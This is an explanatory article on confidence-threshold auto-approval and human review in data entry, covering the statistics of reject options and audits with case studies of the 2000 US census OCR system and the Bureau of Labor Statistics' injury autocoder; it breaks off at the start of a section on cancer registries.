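# Confidence-based auto-approval and human review in AI-assisted data entry

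## How a confidence threshold divides records between machine and reviewer

In confidence-based auto-approval, software reads a document and gives each value a score meant to show how likely it is to be correct. Values that score high enough go straight into a database, and the rest wait for a person to review them. Hospitals, insurers and statistical offices use versions of this method because most of what they receive on paper, by fax or by phone is easy to read, and paying people to retype it is expensive.

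Machine-learning researchers study the same arrangement as prediction with a reject option, in which a model may abstain instead of answering. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) surveys this literature, which goes back more than half a century. The central trade-off is that a model that answers only when it is nearly certain makes few mistakes but leaves most of the work undone.

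A record is one complete entry, such as a patient's form or a page of a register, and a field is one value in it, such as a date or a code. A confidence score is the number attached to a value. The organisation accepts a value or record without full review if its score is at or above the threshold.

### One form, from fax to database

Suppose a clinic faxes a referral to a hospital. It has a name, a date of birth, an insurance number and a dozen other entries, some typed and some handwritten. The hospital's software finds and reads the entries, then drafts a record. It reads the date of birth as 3 July 1961, with a confidence score of 0.98. The fax machine left a streak through the insurance number, so the software's best reading of it scores 0.71. Such scores can come from the model's own output probabilities, from a second model, or from how closely several readings of the same page agree.

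The hospital has set its threshold at 0.95. The date of birth clears the threshold, so the software auto-approves it, writing it to the database without a person checking it first. The insurance number falls short and goes to a review queue, where a clerk sees the reading beside a crop of the fax and confirms it, corrects it, or passes it to somebody who can ring the clinic. Some organisations queue only the doubtful field, while others hold the whole record for review.

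In *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition*, a theoretical paper about invoices and bank statements, Lonkar (2026) asks for separate counts of machine errors the reviewer corrected, machine errors they accepted, correct values they needlessly changed, and ambiguous cases they escalated. Without those counts, an organisation doesn't know what its human review achieves.

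Nobody will look at the date of birth again unless it turns up in the audit sample, a random draw of auto-approved records that people check against the original faxes. After launch, only the audit directly measures errors in auto-approved records. Before launch, a team can measure them using a gold standard, a sample whose correct values somebody established independently and carefully. The audit has to continue because of drift, a change in the incoming documents over time or between sites. Clinics redesign their forms and new clinics join, so a threshold that was right at first may be wrong six months later.

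Hendrickx and colleagues explain why drift causes trouble by distinguishing ambiguity from novelty. In ambiguity, the page doesn't settle the answer (a digit could be a 1 or a 7). In novelty, the page is unlike anything in the training data. Many models learn only to tell possible answers apart, not to measure how familiar a page is, so they can give a high score to a misreading of a new kind of form.

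### What a useful score looks like

Coverage and selective risk describe what a threshold does. Coverage is the share of values or records that the system auto-approves, and selective risk is the share of those that are wrong. Neither means much without the other, since any system can reach a very low selective risk by approving almost nothing. Raising the threshold either lowers coverage or leaves it unchanged. It usually lowers selective risk too, but Lonkar points out that no theorem guarantees this. The effect depends on whether the errors tend to have low confidence scores, which someone has to check on data.

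Calibration is how closely confidence scores match actual accuracy. If the scores are well calibrated, about 90% of the values with a score of 0.9 are correct. Discrimination is how well the score ranks correct values above wrong ones. The usual measure is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which equals the chance that a randomly chosen correct value has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect ranking.

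Calibration alone does not make a confidence score useful for routing. Suppose software extracts 95% of records correctly and gives every record a score of 0.95. The score is perfectly calibrated, but its AUROC is 0.5 because it does not distinguish correct records from incorrect ones. A threshold of 0.95 approves every record, including the incorrect ones, and a threshold of 0.96 sends every record to the clerks. The hospital could divide the records at random, but the approved part would still contain 5% errors, however small it was. Geist and Wilkinson (1992), in *OCR Error Rate Versus Rejection Rate for Isolated Handprint Characters*, derived the converse, that a system is rejecting at random if its error rate stays flat as its rejection rate rises.

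Poor calibration does less harm when the scores still rank correct values above wrong ones. If every correct value had a score of 0.60 and every wrong one 0.55, the scores would be badly calibrated, but a threshold of 0.58 would separate the two groups without a mistake. Hendrickx and colleagues note that an accurate ranking is often sufficient. The hospital then needs a gold-standard sample to choose the threshold. It calculates coverage and selective risk for each candidate threshold on that sample and picks from the resulting curve.

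With a calibrated score, the expected selective risk is the average of one minus the score over the approved values, so the hospital can predict it before anyone audits. Calibration also gives the threshold a plain meaning. At a calibrated threshold of 0.95, records right at the cut-off have a 5% chance of error, and all other approved records have a lower chance. People tend to misread this as a 5% error rate among all approved records.

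Confidence scores also need to be checked at the level where the approval decision is made. Lonkar warns that well-calibrated scores for single characters or words do not automatically translate into a calibrated probability for a whole document. For example, software can read every digit of an amount correctly but enter the amount in the wrong column.

### Errors left in the whole pipeline

Selective risk covers only the approved records. What ends up in the database also depends on the clerks, who miss some errors and introduce others. The error rate of the whole pipeline is

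coverage × selective risk + (1 − coverage) × error rate left after review.

If the software processes 10,000 records with a 5% error rate, it gets 500 wrong. Suppose the threshold approves 7,000 of them, and 1% of those, or 70, are wrong. Clerks review the other 3,000 and leave 2%, or 60, wrong. The database then contains 130 errors, a rate of 1.3%. Clerks reviewing all 10,000 records with the same 2% error rate would leave 200 errors, so the threshold produces fewer errors with clerks reviewing only 30% of the records. If every record had the same confidence score and a random 70% were approved, the database would contain 410 errors, 350 in the approved records and 60 in the reviewed ones.

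By this formula, the mixed pipeline leaves fewer errors than full review exactly when selective risk is below the error rate the auto-approved records would have had after human review. Here selective risk is 1% and that error rate is 2%, so the mixed pipeline leaves fewer errors.

The comparison makes the fairly strong assumption that clerks leave 2% of records wrong whichever records they review. The 3,000 queued records are the hard ones. They contain 430 of the 500 original errors, an error rate of about 14%, which the clerks reduce to 2%. The result would be the same if the clerks missed about 14% of the errors they reviewed (60 of 430) and never made a correct value wrong. If they missed 14% of errors in any set of records, reviewing all 10,000 would leave only about 70 errors, well below the pipeline's 130.

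Which description is more accurate probably depends on the job. When clerks type each value afresh from the image, their error rate has little to do with how well the software read it. If they instead check the software's reading and click "confirm", they can leave an error only where the software made one or where they change a correct value. An organisation that wants to claim its pipeline beats full review has to measure how its own reviewers handle the easy records as well as the queued ones.

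### Where to put the threshold

The standard threshold rule goes back to C. K. Chow, an engineer who worked on machines for reading printed characters at the Burroughs Corporation. *An optimum character recognition system using decision functions* (Chow, 1957) treated recognition as a statistical decision with penalties and, as an alternative, sought the lowest error rate at a given rejection rate. *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (Chow, 1970) gave an optimal rejection rule and a general relation between errors and rejections. If the penalty is 1 for an error and c for a rejection, the rule is to accept an answer when its probability of being correct exceeds 1 − c.

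Chow's rule puts a single price on a rejection. In data entry the rejected record goes to a clerk who may also get it wrong, so the rule needs one more term. Let p be the probability that the record is correct and h the chance that a reviewed record is still wrong. Approving the record costs, on average, (1 − p) × error cost. Reviewing it costs the review itself plus h × error cost. Approval is cheaper when

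(1 − p) × error cost < review cost + h × error cost,

and dividing by the error cost and rearranging gives

p > 1 − (review cost ÷ error cost) − h.

Lonkar derives the same condition. If a review costs $1, an error costs $50 and h = 0.02, the threshold is 1 − 1/50 − 0.02 = 0.96. Varying one input at a time changes the threshold as follows.

| Review cost | Error cost | h | Threshold |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
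| $1 | $50 | 0.02 | 0.96 |
| $0.25 | $50 | 0.02 | 0.975 |
| $5 | $50 | 0.02 | 0.88 |
| $1 | $10 | 0.02 | 0.88 |
| $1 | $500 | 0.02 | 0.978 |
| $1 | $50 | 0 | 0.98 |
| $1 | $50 | 0.10 | 0.88 |

The threshold rises when reviews are cheaper or errors are more expensive. The last row shows that the organisation should approve more records without review when its reviewers are less accurate, because a review that leaves one record in ten wrong isn't worth much. However expensive errors become, the threshold never rises above 1 − h, which is 0.98 for most of the table, because beyond that point a reviewer is more likely to leave the record wrong than the software was to get it wrong.

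That ceiling comes from treating h as the same for every record. If clerks instead miss a fixed share m of the errors in the records they review, reviewing is worthwhile whenever (1 − p) × (1 − m) × error cost exceeds the review cost, and the threshold becomes 1 − review cost ÷ ((1 − m) × error cost). With the 14% miss rate from the example, a $1 review and a $50 error, the threshold is about 0.977 instead of 0.96, and it keeps rising towards 1 as errors get more expensive. When errors are very costly, the choice between these two models matters more than fine-tuning any of the inputs.

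The rule's decision depends only on which side of the threshold p falls. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives an example with c = 0.2, where the decision is the same whether p is 0.88 or 0.96, because both exceed 0.8. But a score that is badly off near the threshold puts records on the wrong side, and Hendrickx and colleagues advise against applying Chow's rule directly to confidence scores that a model has estimated from data. They prefer methods that find the threshold from the system's measured error rates and the costs. In practice the hospital would use the rule to understand the trade-off and a gold standard to find the actual threshold.

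A single threshold for everything is also hard to defend. Hendrickx and colleagues point out that it assumes the score is equally accurate across all inputs. It also assumes that all errors cost the same. A wrong middle initial might cost $2, which gives a threshold of 0.48 at $1 a review and h = 0.02. An insurance number that bills the wrong patient might cost $500, which gives a threshold of 0.978. The rule therefore implies separate thresholds for separate fields, but these need more labelled data because the hospital has to estimate error rates within each field, not just overall.

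Many organisations can't choose the threshold on cost alone, because they have a fixed number of reviewers. If the team can handle 3,000 records a day, the threshold has to send 3,000 to review. This is Chow's 1957 problem of minimising errors at a given rejection rate. Lonkar adds a maximum tolerable error rate as a second constraint. Sometimes no threshold satisfies both. Lonkar holds that the system then doesn't qualify for unattended use, and that nobody should loosen the limits after seeing the test results.

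### Many fields to a record, and how many records to audit

Vendors and researchers often report accuracy per field, but the person using the database usually cares whether the whole record is correct. If software reads each of a form's 20 fields correctly 99% of the time and the errors are independent, only about 82% of records (0.99^20) will be fully correct. For 99% of records to be fully correct, the error rate per field would need to be about 0.05%.

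Errors in different fields are rarely independent. A bad fax causes errors in several fields at once, so errors are concentrated in fewer records and the share of clean records rises above 82%. That share can't exceed 99%, which it reaches only if all the errors fall in the same records. Finding the actual share requires counting the clean records.

Coverage shrinks in the same way. If each field has a 95% chance of clearing its threshold, again independently, only about 36% of 20-field records will clear it on all fields. If an organisation holds back the whole record whenever one field is doubtful, it will send nearly two thirds of its records to the queue even though 95% of its fields passed. Queueing only the doubtful fields avoids most of that work, but the clerk then sees each value out of context and may not notice that an approved value in the same record is wrong.

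The number of records an audit has to check depends on the error rate it must rule out and the confidence required. Suppose the hospital wants to show with 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of its auto-approved records are wrong. It draws n records at random, checks them and finds no errors. If the true error rate were 1%, the chance of drawing n clean records in a row would be 0.99 to the power n, so n must be large enough to bring this below 5%. Solving for n gives log 0.05 ÷ log 0.99, which is 298.1, so the hospital needs 299 records without an error. The general form, which Lonkar states as an exact binomial bound, is n ≥ log α ÷ log(1 − η), where η is the error rate to rule out and α is one minus the confidence. Ruling out an error rate of 0.1% at the same confidence takes about 3,000 clean records.

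Even a system with a true error rate of 0.5%, well within the target, has only about a 22% chance of showing no errors in 299 records. If the auditors find one error, they need 473 records in total to make the same claim. An organisation should therefore expect to audit many more than 299 records unless its approved records are almost perfect.

The bound also assumes independent draws. Lonkar warns against counting pages from one bank statement, or invoices on one supplier's template, as separate trials, because if the software misreads one, it will probably misread the rest. Three hundred forms from three clinics may carry little more information than a handful. When several fields are tested, ten separate bounds at 95% confidence don't give 95% confidence that all ten hold. An error rate measured on the same sample used to choose the threshold will look too good, so Lonkar asks for one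 sample to set the threshold and a fresh one to test it once. Some newer methods account for this uncertainty when choosing the threshold.

### Character recognition and the 2000 census

The US Census Bureau used this design nationally in 2000, after about a decade of research. In the 1990 census, clerks typed in the handwritten answers. Afterwards, the Bureau and the National Institute of Standards and Technology organised two open tests of optical character recognition (OCR), which turns images of writing into text.

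Geist and Wilkinson used the 1992 test's results for 58,646 isolated handwritten digits to plot each system's error rate on the digits it accepted against the share it rejected. Nearly all the curves fell steeply at first and then flattened. The curve they fitted to one entrant, AEG, starts at 3.5% errors with nothing rejected and falls to about 1.5% when the system rejects 5% of digits, 0.7% at 10% and 0.4% at 15%. The gains shrink because the system rejects its lowest-ranked digits first, and those are wrong most often. About 64 of every 100 digits were wrong at the very bottom of AEG's ranking, but after the system had rejected a tenth of all digits, fewer than 10 of the next 100 were wrong. The cost rule determines where to stop rejecting, so at a threshold of 0.96, the last record worth reviewing has a 4% chance of being wrong.

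Geist also personally classified 10,000 of the test digits, marking the unreadable ones with a question mark. After setting aside 1.2% this way, Geist misclassified 0.35% of the rest, less than a quarter of the best machine's error rate at the same level of rejection. This result comes from only one reader and one set of digits.

The second test came closer to real census work. *The Second Census Optical Character Recognition Systems Conference* (Geist, Wilkinson and colleagues, 1994) reports a test of ten groups' systems on handwritten answers about industry and occupation from 1990 forms. The organisers scored the original census keyers as an eleventh participant. When the machines rejected between 40 and 60% of the answers, several were more accurate on the rest than the keyers, who had rejected none. The comparison favours the machines, because the keyers also had to enter the harder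 answers. Routing, though, only requires a machine to identify some answers that it reads well. The paper leaves open how to set rejection levels for a particular use and how best to have people correct rejected answers.

The U.S. Census Bureau's *Census 2000 Data Capture* (2004) describes a system, built by Lockheed Martin, that processed about 152 million forms and 1.5 billion pages. Scanners imaged each page, one program detected marks in check-boxes, and an OCR program read the handwriting, using dictionaries and several candidate readings for each character. When confidence in a field was too low, the system showed an image of that field to a keyer, who retyped all of it. The contract required 99% accuracy for check-boxes, 98% for letters and 98.5% for numerals. The standard for keyers working from images was lower, at 96.5%.

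According to the Bureau's programme plan, low-confidence readings were often correct, so many fields went to keyers unnecessarily. This happened more often with names than with other fields, especially with the middle initials of people further down the household list. Some check-box questions went to keyers whatever their confidence score, because more than one tick could be a valid answer. The Bureau checked keyers' entries against the OCR reading, a second keyer's entry, or both.

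A separate check also sent returns to human reviewers when the household size written on the form didn't match a count of the people listed on it. Rosenthal (2003), in *DCS 2000 Data Capture Audit Resolution Process*, found that 2.11% of 126.9 million returns failed this check and went to clerks, who looked at the images. The check doesn't use the confidence score, so it can catch a confident misreading that a threshold would let through. Rosenthal estimated that without the check, the Bureau would have had up to 369,000 more households to follow up.

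*Evaluation of the Quality of the Data Capture System* (Conklin 2003) is the official evaluation of accuracy. The Bureau had staff rekey a sample of 768,000 short and 768,000 long forms from the images after the forms had been through the system. Where the two versions differed, analysts judged what the respondent had most likely meant. Among fields that the machine accepted, the median error rate was 1.0 to 1.1% for handwriting and 1.2 to 1.5% for check-boxes. For fields that the machine rejected and keyers typed in, it was 4.8 to 5.3%. The machine had accepted 78.9% of the handwritten fields, 24.9 million out of 31.5 million.

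The four- or fivefold difference in error rates overstates the machine's advantage over people, because the keyers got the fields that the machine couldn't read. Conklin describes these as particularly hard for human or machine. For questions that appear only once on a form, the method of capture made no statistically significant difference to the error rate. Some of the keyers' errors arose because their instructions were to type what they saw and also to apply editing rules, such as filling a field with nines when an amount exceeded a limit. In income fields filled with nines, the Bureau's statisticians found an error rate of nearly 45%. The Bureau took the sample before the forms had passed every quality check, and the sample wasn't representative of the population. Conklin regards the figures as upper limits on the errors due to the technology itself.

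A second study, by the Rochester Institute of Technology Research Corporation, sampled live production data and found lower error rates throughout. The U.S. Census Bureau reports that accuracy was 99.6% for machine-read handwriting, over 97.8% for keyed fields and 99.3% for the two combined. The studies used different samples and classified errors differently, and the Rochester analysts did not count an error against keyers when the handwriting was ambiguous or the rules were open to interpretation.

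The Rochester figures allow a rare test of the pipeline formula on a real system. In the first pass, which captured the basic questions asked of everyone, the machine accepted about 81% of handwritten fields. The formula therefore gives an overall error rate of 0.81 × 0.4% + 0.19 × 2.2%, or roughly 0.7%. This agrees with the merged accuracy of 99.3%, although the merged figure also covers a second pass, which had harder questions and a machine acceptance rate of only 64.8%. More than half of the errors in the 0.7% estimate come from the roughly one-fifth of fields that people typed.

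## Coding workplace injuries at the US Bureau of Labor Statistics

The Bureau of Labor Statistics, the federal agency that compiles US data on jobs and prices, applies a confidence threshold when turning free text into codes, a harder task than the census software's job of copying what people wrote. Each year its Survey of Occupational Injuries and Illnesses collects 200,000 to 300,000 short accounts of workplace injuries from employers. The Bureau codes them so that it can count, for instance, how many janitors broke an arm in a fall.

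Alexander Measure's *Autocoding the Survey of Occupational Injuries and Illnesses* gives the example of a worker who slipped while mopping a gym floor.

| Field | Employer's answer | Code |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Occupation | sanitation worker | 37-2011 (janitor) |
| Nature of injury | fractured right arm | 111 (fracture) |
| Part of body | fractured right arm | 420 (arm) |
| Event | slipped on wet floor and fell | 422 (fall, slipping) |
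| Source | wet floor | 6620 (floor) |

The source is whatever directly caused the injury. A sixth code, the secondary source, covers anything else that contributed to it, such as ice that a worker slipped on. Most cases have no secondary source.

Measure, an economist at the Bureau, helped lead its move to automatic coding. In *Artificial Intelligence in Data Processing*, Measure (2013) estimated that coding by hand took about five minutes per case, for a total of more than 20,000 hours a year. Coders had to choose among 840 occupation codes, 1,400 source codes and 440 event codes, often from vague text.

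The Bureau's first coding program, or autocoder, had a separate statistical model for each field. Each model learned from past cases how strongly particular words were associated with particular codes, and it gave every possible code for a new case a probability. In Measure's simplified example, the job title "assistant mechanic" gets probabilities of 0.05, 0.25 and 0.70 for three codes, so the software picks the third, with a confidence score of 0.70.

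According to the Department of Labor's *Artificial Intelligence Use Case Inventory* (2025), the Bureau began using the autocoder in 2012, only for review. Measure proposed, among other uses, having it flag human codes that looked unlikely. The software started assigning some occupation codes itself with the 2014 survey. The Bureau's handbook page, *Survey of Occupational Injuries and Illnesses*, explains that state and regional staff are told to review and validate all automatically assigned codes, so this wasn't strictly auto-approval. How many errors that review catches depends on what people do when an answer is already on the screen, which the Bureau has studied separately.

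### The machine against the manual process

For the first comparison, the software learned from 250,000 cases, and Measure compared its codes with those people had assigned to 10,000 others. It matched 80% of the occupation codes but only 49% of the event codes. Some of the mismatches could have been human errors, so the Bureau had three people recode each of 1,000 cases. These coders matched 66% of the original occupation codes and 47% of the event codes, and they did worse than the software in every field except body part. The software reproduced the original codes about as well as a person did, but some of those codes might have been wrong, and there was no gold standard to check them against.

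To build the gold standard, the Bureau took a random sample of 1,000 cases from the 2011 survey. It hid the original codes and sent each case to three experts in different regions, who recoded it independently (Measure, 2017, *Deep neural networks for worker injury autocoding*). Experts in the national office then settled any disagreements. The table gives the percentage of cases in which each method matched the gold standard.

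| Field | Manual process | First autocoder | Neural network |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Occupation | 68.3 | 74.3 | 78.6 |
| Nature | 82.0 | 88.2 | 91.1 |
| Part of body | 84.6 | 87.4 | 91.9 |
| Event | 52.2 | 61.7 | 69.8 |
| Source | 62.7 | 65.8 | 75.8 |

The neural-network column comes from Measure's 2017 test, whose results for the manual process were within two points of the figures here. The network uses word order, so it can distinguish a man falling on a car from a car falling on a man. On average, it made 39% fewer errors than the manual process.

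The manual column reflects the full process, in which people coded the cases, automated checks looked for inconsistencies, and state and national staff reviewed the results. The first autocoder was more accurate than this process in all five fields, but its lead depended on how detailed the codes were. When Measure compared only the first two digits of each code, which give the broad group, the manual process was slightly more accurate than a similar early autocoder on event (82.1% against 81.4%) and source (78.7% against 77.1%). The neural network was more accurate than both at that level too.

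Overall accuracy can also be high even when rare codes are often wrong. Measure calculated an F1 score for each code, which combines how often the code is correct when assigned with how often it is assigned when it applies, and then averaged the scores, weighting every code equally. For nature of injury, the neural network averaged 54.0 out of 100, although its accuracy was 91.1%. The manual process averaged 38.2.

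### What expert disagreement does to an accuracy target

When Measure compared the experts' codes in pairs, they agreed only 70.4% of the time. One cause is text that fits two codes equally well. For example, the job title "firefighter/paramedic" fits both the code for firefighters and the code for paramedics.

When two experts give different codes, at least one is wrong. They disagreed 29.6% of the time, so at least half that share of their individual codes, 14.8%, were wrong. Their average accuracy was therefore at most 85.2%, whichever answers the national office chose.

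A target like the 98% that the census contract set for letters would make little sense here. No expert could be expected to meet it, and some of the software's apparent errors would only be cases where its code differed from the panel's judgment. The binomial bound on audit samples, which needs 299 records without an error to rule out a 1% error rate, is of little use for the same reason.

Software could exceed 85.2%, because a model trained on more than a million coded cases can average out the habits of individual coders and so may match the panel more often than a single expert does. But Measure argues that only a change to the survey or the classification can remove the ambiguities. A more sensible target is to do better than the existing process on the same cases, and the Bureau's method for choosing a threshold uses this target directly.

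### Searching for the best mixture

For every case in the gold standard, the Bureau had the panel's answer, the code from the manual process, and the software's code with its score. Measure's search uses all of them, one field at a time:

1. Choose a threshold between 0 and 100%.
2. Take the software's code for each case that scores above it, and the human code for each of the others.
3. Count how many codes in this mixture match the panel's answers.
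4. Repeat for every other threshold, and keep the one with the most matches.

When the threshold is zero, the software codes every case and gets 74.3% of occupations right, compared with 68.3% when the threshold is so high that people code every case. Dividing the cases between software and people can be more accurate than using either alone, because people can often read entries that the software can't. *OSS in the Federal Statistical System* (David Oh, 2024) gives the example of "lansaper", which a person recognises as "landscaper".

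The first and last rows of the table below use the real occupation results, and the rows between them are invented to show how the search works.

| Threshold | Codes from software | Share of those wrong | Correct codes in all 1,000 cases |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1,000 | 25.7% | 743 |
| 0.5 | 850 | 17.1% | 780 |
| 0.7 | 700 | 10.7% | 778 |
| 0.9 | 500 | 5.0% | 758 |
| None reach it | 0 | – | 683 |

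The search would choose a threshold of 0.5. Lowering the threshold from 0.7 to 0.5 gives the software another 150 cases, of which it codes 80 correctly and people would have coded 78 correctly. Below 0.5, people are more accurate, so those cases stay with them. This is the earlier cost rule with the cost of a review set to zero, so the choice depends only on whether the software or a person is more likely to be right.

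An organisation that allowed no more than 5% of the software's codes to be wrong would have to set the threshold at 0.9, and its finished data would contain 22 more errors than under the Bureau's approach. The 5% limit controls selective risk, while the Bureau's search minimises errors in the whole database, even if that means accepting software codes that are wrong one time in six.

The better aim depends on how much harm a single error can do. A fixed limit makes sense if a wrong value could send a patient for the wrong treatment. The Bureau uses the survey only for statistics, and nobody can use an employer's answers for regulation, so a wrong code does little harm to any particular person. The current Department of Labor's *SI Use Case Inventory* accordingly doesn't class the autocoder as high-impact. (SI stands for "super intelligence", the US administration's term for AI.) Still, software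 tends to make the same mistake on every similar narrative, and those mistakes add up in one published count, whereas scattered human errors partly cancel. A search that only counts matches doesn't distinguish between these two kinds of error.

In the example, a threshold of 0.5 beats 0.7 by two cases in 1,000. That difference could easily be due to chance, so it is weak evidence that 0.5 is better.

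### Ten years of automatic coding

The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Percent of SOII codes automatically assigned by survey year* gives the percentage of codes assigned automatically for each field in the SOII, the bureau's injury survey.

| Survey year | Occupation | Nature | Part of body | Event | Source | Secondary source |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2014 | 26 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
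| 2015 | 60 | 42 | 57 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2016 | 75 | 70 | 68 | 14 | 25 | 0 |
| 2017 | 77 | 70 | 68 | 46 | 46 | 0 |
| 2018 | 86 | 94 | 93 | 59 | 74 | 0 |
| 2019 | 90 | 94 | 91 | 73 | 71 | 91 |
| 2020 | 65 | 73 | 70 | 66 | 50 | 73 |
| 2021 | 81 | 95 | 91 | 95 | 94 | 93 |
| 2022 | 83 | 95 | 95 | 93 | 92 | 94 |
| 2023 | 89 | 72 | 82 | 81 | 84 | 79 |

The Bureau began automatic coding with occupation. It did not add event and source, the two main fields with the lowest accuracy, until 2016, and it added the secondary source in 2019. By then the software was assigning about 85% of codes. In Nextgov's *How the Bureau of Labor Statistics is Ditching Hand-coding Data* (2019), Measure said staff were using the time saved to contact companies and review the coded results.

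Coverage fell in 2023, when the Bureau of Labor Statistics switched to a comprehensively revised system of injury codes. Its *Supporting Statement for Survey of Occupational Injuries and Illnesses* attributes the decline to less training data under the new system and describes it as expected and temporary. Coverage across all fields was about 81% for 2023 and had recovered to 84% partway through the 2024 survey. Measure had warned in 2017 that new classifications might force a return to manual coding until enough examples existed.

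The table supports this explanation. Coverage fell for all five injury fields, including from 95 to 72% for nature of injury, but rose from 83 to 89% for occupation, whose codes hadn't changed. In Oh's 2024 slides, the worker who slipped in the gym has new codes for nature, event and source, presumably because of the revision. Occupation codes had their own revision in 2019, but the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Occupational Safety and Health Changes to OIICS, NAICS and SOC* describes those changes as not extensive, and coverage rose that year.

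In 2020, the figure for occupation fell from 90 to 65%, and the figures for every other field fell too. The supporting statement doesn't explain why. It says the Bureau introduced a newer kind of language model, the transformer, with the 2020 survey, though Oh dates that change to 2021. The Bureau may have set its thresholds more cautiously because the model was new, but neither source says so.

The pandemic is an obvious possible cause. COVID-19 had no injury code of its own, so coders put it under "other diseases due to viruses, not elsewhere classified". The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *How COVID-19 is reflected in the SOII data* gives an estimate of 390,020 such cases in private industry for 2020. According to the bureau, they made up 33.2% of all private-industry cases in which someone missed work. The previous published estimate, for 2015, was 20 cases. A model trained on data from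 earlier years would have had almost no similar cases to learn from.

But the differences between fields don't fully fit this explanation. Occupation fell the most, by 25 points, even though it depends mainly on the job title, which is as easy to identify for a nurse with COVID-19 as for a nurse with a sprained back. Event fell by only seven points, although COVID-19 was as new to that field as to any other. If the Bureau sent whole COVID-19 cases to its staff, that would explain the large drop in occupation but not the small one in event. The Bureau's page on COVID-19 doesn't mention the autocoder, so the cause remains a guess.

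These yearly figures also measure only coverage. When unfamiliar text lowers the scores, more cases go to people, as intended. The figures don't show whether the codes still above the threshold had become less accurate.

### Auditing the approved records

Measure advises handling unexpected changes by moving slowly, keeping people involved, and holding back a sample of cases to "continually reassess". The slide gives no more detail, but standard quality-control methods supply the rest of the design.

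Corrections from the review queue can't replace the held-back sample, because they only cover records that scored below the threshold. Suppose a new illness appears and the software codes it as influenza with a score of 0.97, so none of those records reaches the queue. The share of queued records that clerks correct stays the same, and a manager who watches that share won't notice the problem. The share can also rise when the software improves, because a better model leaves only the hardest records for people.

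The people who code the held-back cases shouldn't see the software's answer, just as the Bureau's experts couldn't see the original codes. One blind coder per case is enough at first, but a second expert has to settle any disagreement between the coder and the software. When experts agree with each other only 70% of the time, counting every disagreement as a software error would make the software look far worse than it is. This method still misses mistakes that the coder and the software both make.

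Blind coding also protects the training data from errors. The Bureau retrains its model every year on past cases, and the software assigned 92% of the codes for 2022. If staff miss a mistake when they validate those codes, the next model learns it as correct.

A simple random sample would consist mostly of common records from the largest contributors. To find a problem in one field or one office, auditors need a minimum number of records from each, and they must weight the results by each group's share of the total. Suppose one state supplies 9,000 approved codes and another 1,000, and auditors check 300 from each, finding 2% wrong in the first and 10% in the second. Pooling the two samples gives an error rate of 6%, but the larger state supplies 90% of the codes, so the weighted estimate is 0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 10%, or 2.8%. For the same reason, auditors should draw extra records with rare codes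 or with scores just above the threshold.

This would be practical for the injury survey. Forty-two states and the District of Columbia planned to take part in 2025. With 300 narratives from each, a first blind coding of all 12,900 would take about 1,075 hours at five minutes apiece, roughly a twentieth of Measure's estimate for coding everything by hand. Splitting each state's sample further by industry would quickly require too much coding time.

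In the UK's 2021 census, the Office for National Statistics checked a 1% sample of coded records against a separate quality target for each question. It did this after both the software and the clerks had finished, so the sample measured their combined output. An agency running an annual survey needs its results sooner, and it should set the size of its audit as a number of records rather than a percentage. A 1% sample is 10,000 records out of a million but only 100 out of 10,000, which is too few to detect a modest change.

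### Control limits and when to stop

An audited error rate varies by chance, and control limits show how much variation to ignore. Suppose a gold-standard test put the error rate of approved event codes at 10%, and auditors check 300 of these codes each month. If nothing changes, the monthly rate will have a standard deviation of √(0.1 × 0.9 ÷ 300), or about 1.7 percentage points. The usual limits are three standard deviations either side of the baseline, here about 4.8% and 15.2%. A monthly rate of 12% is therefore no reason to act, but one of 16% would rarely occur by chance alone. A rate below the lower limit also needs investigation, since the auditors may have become careless.

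Wide limits prevent false alarms but are slow to detect real increases in the error rate. If the true rate jumped to 15%, one month's sample would have slightly less than an even chance of crossing the upper limit. At 12%, the chance would be about one in 20. Auditors therefore also look for runs, such as eight months in a row above the baseline, which would happen by chance in only about one in 256 eight-month stretches.

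A sudden fall in coverage, like the Bureau's in 2020, is a warning even without an audit that something about the documents, the model or the threshold has changed. Unfamiliar words are another warning sign. The National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health, a US research agency, runs a similar autocoder. According to its paper *100 million and counting*, staff retrain the autocoder on expert-coded records when unfamiliar job and industry names appear. Neither sign would catch the new illness with a score of 0.97, so they can't replace the audit.

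When a field exceeds its limit, the right response depends on the scores of the wrong codes. If most of the errors are just above the threshold, the score still ranks records properly, and raising the threshold for that field will send the doubtful ones to people. If errors are just as common among the highest scores, no threshold will separate them from the correct codes, and the organisation should suspend automatic assignment for that field or office. An organisation with the Bureau's aim should also check how accurately people code the same cases, because sending records to staff who make more mistakes than the software would lower the quality of the data.

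Planned changes should be dealt with before any audit results arrive. A score of 0.8 may mean something different after a model is retrained, so each retraining requires a new threshold search. A revised code system also makes the old gold standard obsolete, because its answers use retired codes. The safest course is to suspend auto-approval for the affected fields when the revision takes effect, have experts code a new sample, and resume auto-approval for each field once the software has passed a test on it.

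## Reading pathology reports for US cancer registries

Cancer registries also turn free text into codes. A registry records every cancer in its area so that epidemiologists can track how many people develop each kind and how long they survive. The Bureau of Labor Statistics sets a threshold for each field, but the registries mostly accept all the codes from a document together or send the document to a person. The National Cancer Institute (NCI) runs a US network of registries called SEER (Surveillance, Epidemiology, and End Results). According to slides the NCI presented in March 2024, SEER covers about 48% of the population and more than 850,000 new cases a year, with about 3.6 separate records to combine for each case.

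Much of the information comes from pathology reports, in which a pathologist describes and diagnoses a tissue sample. Registry staff code five items from each report. *Global explainability of a deep abstaining classifier* (Dhaubhadel, Mohd-Yusof and colleagues, 2025) reproduces a report on a left lung biopsy. Staff would give that report codes like these.

| Item | What it records | Possible codes | Code for the biopsy |
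| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Site | Organ where the cancer began | 70 | C34 (lung) |
| Subsite | Part of that organ | 324 | C349 (part not stated) |
| Histology | Type of tumour | 626 | 8070 (squamous cell carcinoma) |
| Behaviour | Whether it is benign or malignant, for example | 4 | 3 (malignant) |
| Laterality | Side of the body | 7 | 2 (left) |

Even this short report could be miscoded, because it gives two diagnoses. The final diagnosis is squamous carcinoma, but a preliminary diagnosis further down is "non-small cell carcinoma", a broader group that includes squamous carcinoma and has its own code. A trained coder knows to use the more specific code, but software has to learn this from examples.

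### When the software codes a report by itself

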